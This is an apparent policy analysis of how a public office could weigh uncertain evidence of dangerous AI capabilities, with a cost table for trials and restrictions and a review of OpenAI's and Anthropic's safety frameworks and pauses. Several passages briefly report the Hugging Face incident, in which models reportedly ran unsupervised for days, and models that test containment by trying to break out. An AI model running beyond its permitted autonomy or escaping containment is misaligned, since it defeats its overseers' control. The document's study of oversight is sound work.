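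Companies can also influence scores without leaking anything into the training data. Sarma and colleagues recount that OpenAI paid for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Meta entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick, not the version it released, in a public chatbot ranking. The review also cites research in which outside evaluators often measured substantially lower scores than developers had reported.

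The office should therefore give more weight to scores from independent evaluators on questions that developers have never seen. Sarma and colleagues recommend tests that add new questions every month or generate them as the test runs. Contamination is also less of a problem for a simulated attack than for a quiz, because an AI that takes over a network has to carry out the steps as well as know them.

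### Responses between silence and restriction

The calculation so far gives the office only two options, but it could first order a field trial aimed at the danger itself. It might copy the networks of a few hospitals, hire security testers, and randomly choose half of them to use the AI. Suppose this takes a month, costs $500,000 and gives the right answer 90% of the time. A false alarm costs $10 million. If the danger is real, a month's delay does a tenth of the damage of a miss. The expected cost of holding the trial first is then

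c + p·(0.9 × 0.1·M + 0.1·M) + (1 − p) × 0.1·F

where c is the price of the trial. Inside the brackets, the first term is the cost of the delay when the trial detects a real danger, and the second is the cost of failing to detect it. The last term covers the false alarms that the trial itself raises. The table compares the options in millions of dollars.

| Chance of danger | Cost of a miss | Stay silent | Restrict now | Trial first |
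|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 20 | 9.7 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| 24% | 20 | 4.8 | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| 49% | 90 | 43.8 | 5.1 | 9.3 |
| 24% | 90 | 21.6 | 7.6 | 5.4 |

Waiting for the trial is the best choice in three of the four rows. The exception is the third row, where a month is too long to leave hospitals exposed, so the office should restrict the system at once and use the trial to decide whether to lift the restriction. If the trial were so slow that half the damage was done before it ended, waiting would be the best choice only in the second row.

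The office can also take smaller steps, each with its own threshold, where M is the harm that step would prevent. If telling hospitals to install their security updates costs $200,000 when the danger isn't real and prevents $5 million of harm when it is, the threshold is 0.2/5.2, or about 4%. At a 24% chance of danger, the office could send that advice immediately, even if disconnecting the networks would be excessive.

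OpenAI handled its Astra model similarly. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company cited the Hugging Face incident and "preliminary evidence" that Astra might reach its Critical level in cybersecurity as reasons to strengthen its safeguards. It had already paused some work. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI halted one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. After further tests, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. It had therefore accepted some of the delay an alarm would bring while it was still unsure, when a wrong guess would mainly have lost it time.

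A Critical rating does not have to lead to a ban either. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which has the same rating, to a small group of vetted customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research, use by its own staff, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. During research, the model trains without live access to the internet, and other models test the same containment system by trying to break out. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the training runs it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

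Anthropic will wait a fixed 14 days before it lets a new frontier model help build later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends 60 to 90 days, but argues that even a short wait stops a model from starting on its successor immediately. Two weeks is enough time to repeat benchmarks and run simulated attacks, but not for a trial like the eight-week biology study. A wait of 60 to 90 days would cover such a trial's laboratory sessions, though perhaps not the analysis.

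Anthropic also delayed the start of its next big training run by at least six weeks, though no incident had prompted it. The company says this freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. If so, a pause prompted by a false alarm can still be useful, which makes false alarms less harmful than they first appear.

### What existing frameworks act on

OpenAI and Anthropic both have written rules for responding to dangerous capabilities, and neither company's response depends on productivity or revenue. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three capability areas that could lead to severe harm, one of them biology and chemistry. OpenAI assesses its models with automated tests and more detailed reviews, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Even with no new evidence about its own model, OpenAI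 may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk doesn't rise.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dropped the Low and Medium danger levels, leaving only High and Critical. The forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* concedes that the lower levels may have had no practical function, since any decent new model would be at least Medium, but says they made it easier to think about how dangerous different models were. They would also suit a graded system, in which a model could trigger precautions that take little effort long before it reached High.

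Even when a model's rating is clear, people can disagree about which safeguards it requires. When GPT-5.3-Codex became OpenAI's first model rated High in cybersecurity, outside experts said the company had failed to add safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and said the model had not shown that it could. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) notes that the models in the Hugging Face incident reportedly ran on their own for days. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework.

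OpenAI has since proposed common thresholds for the whole industry, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму* (2026). Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each one. To measure progress, OpenAI suggests combining other tests with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Developers can measure perplexity before anyone has tried the model on a task. But it is less direct evidence of real harm than any benchmark of simulated attacks, and the hospital office could not tell from a low perplexity whether the model could break into a network.

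Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also sets capability thresholds, including one for AI that significantly helps people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic doesn't specify in advance which tests will show that a model has reached a threshold, saying it can't yet do so in detail. Instead, it publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months and recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that those risks are under control. This approach lets Anthropic combine benchmarks with other evidence, much as in the worked example, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to establish that a threshold has been crossed.

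For AI research, Anthropic can act on a forecast because its criterion of doubled progress covers progress it either observes or expects. On 10 November 2026 it announced that it had met this threshold, citing its overall pace and the models it expected to build. A day earlier it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true. Only a forecast can trigger an alarm before the capability exists, but forecasts are also the hardest kind of evidence to check.

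The alarm may still have come late, because METR finds it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, nearly four months before the announcement. METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). An office relying on the public report would have used too low a number in its calculation.

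Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, explains that the company commits to pursuing certain safety goals but does not treat the goals themselves as hard commitments. Anthropic's policy also requires an outside review if the company heavily redacts a risk report on models that have crossed the threshold. These consequences are fairly mild, so a false alarm would do Anthropic little harm, and it can declare the threshold met early. But a mild response also prevents less harm when the alarm is correct.

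The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice, a problem it calls the "evaluation gap". Tests can overstate or understate what happens in practice. AI systems' scores on biology tests in 2025 implied more help for novices than a laboratory trial found, while tests of AI working alone understated what spies could do with it. Subtracting a fixed amount from every benchmark score would therefore correct some errors and worsen others.

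Sarma and colleagues recommend matching the evidence to the policy. Governments should base security measures on demonstrated AI capabilities and on whether those capabilities actually help attackers more than defenders. They can base support for workers on observed changes in jobs and productivity, although they have to build the programmes beforehand. On this view, a flat productivity figure could be a good reason to postpone a retraining scheme but not a warning to hospitals.

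They also suggest concrete signs that should make governments reconsider their plans, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks or automating more than half of AI research. But they advise against tripwires that set off a fixed response, because AI has already passed many milestones without much change in policy and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. That is a good argument against automatic restrictions, but it is less persuasive against making small steps automatic, such as a trial or a security advisory. These do little harm if the signal is wrong, and officials could otherwise put them off while they argue about what the signal means.
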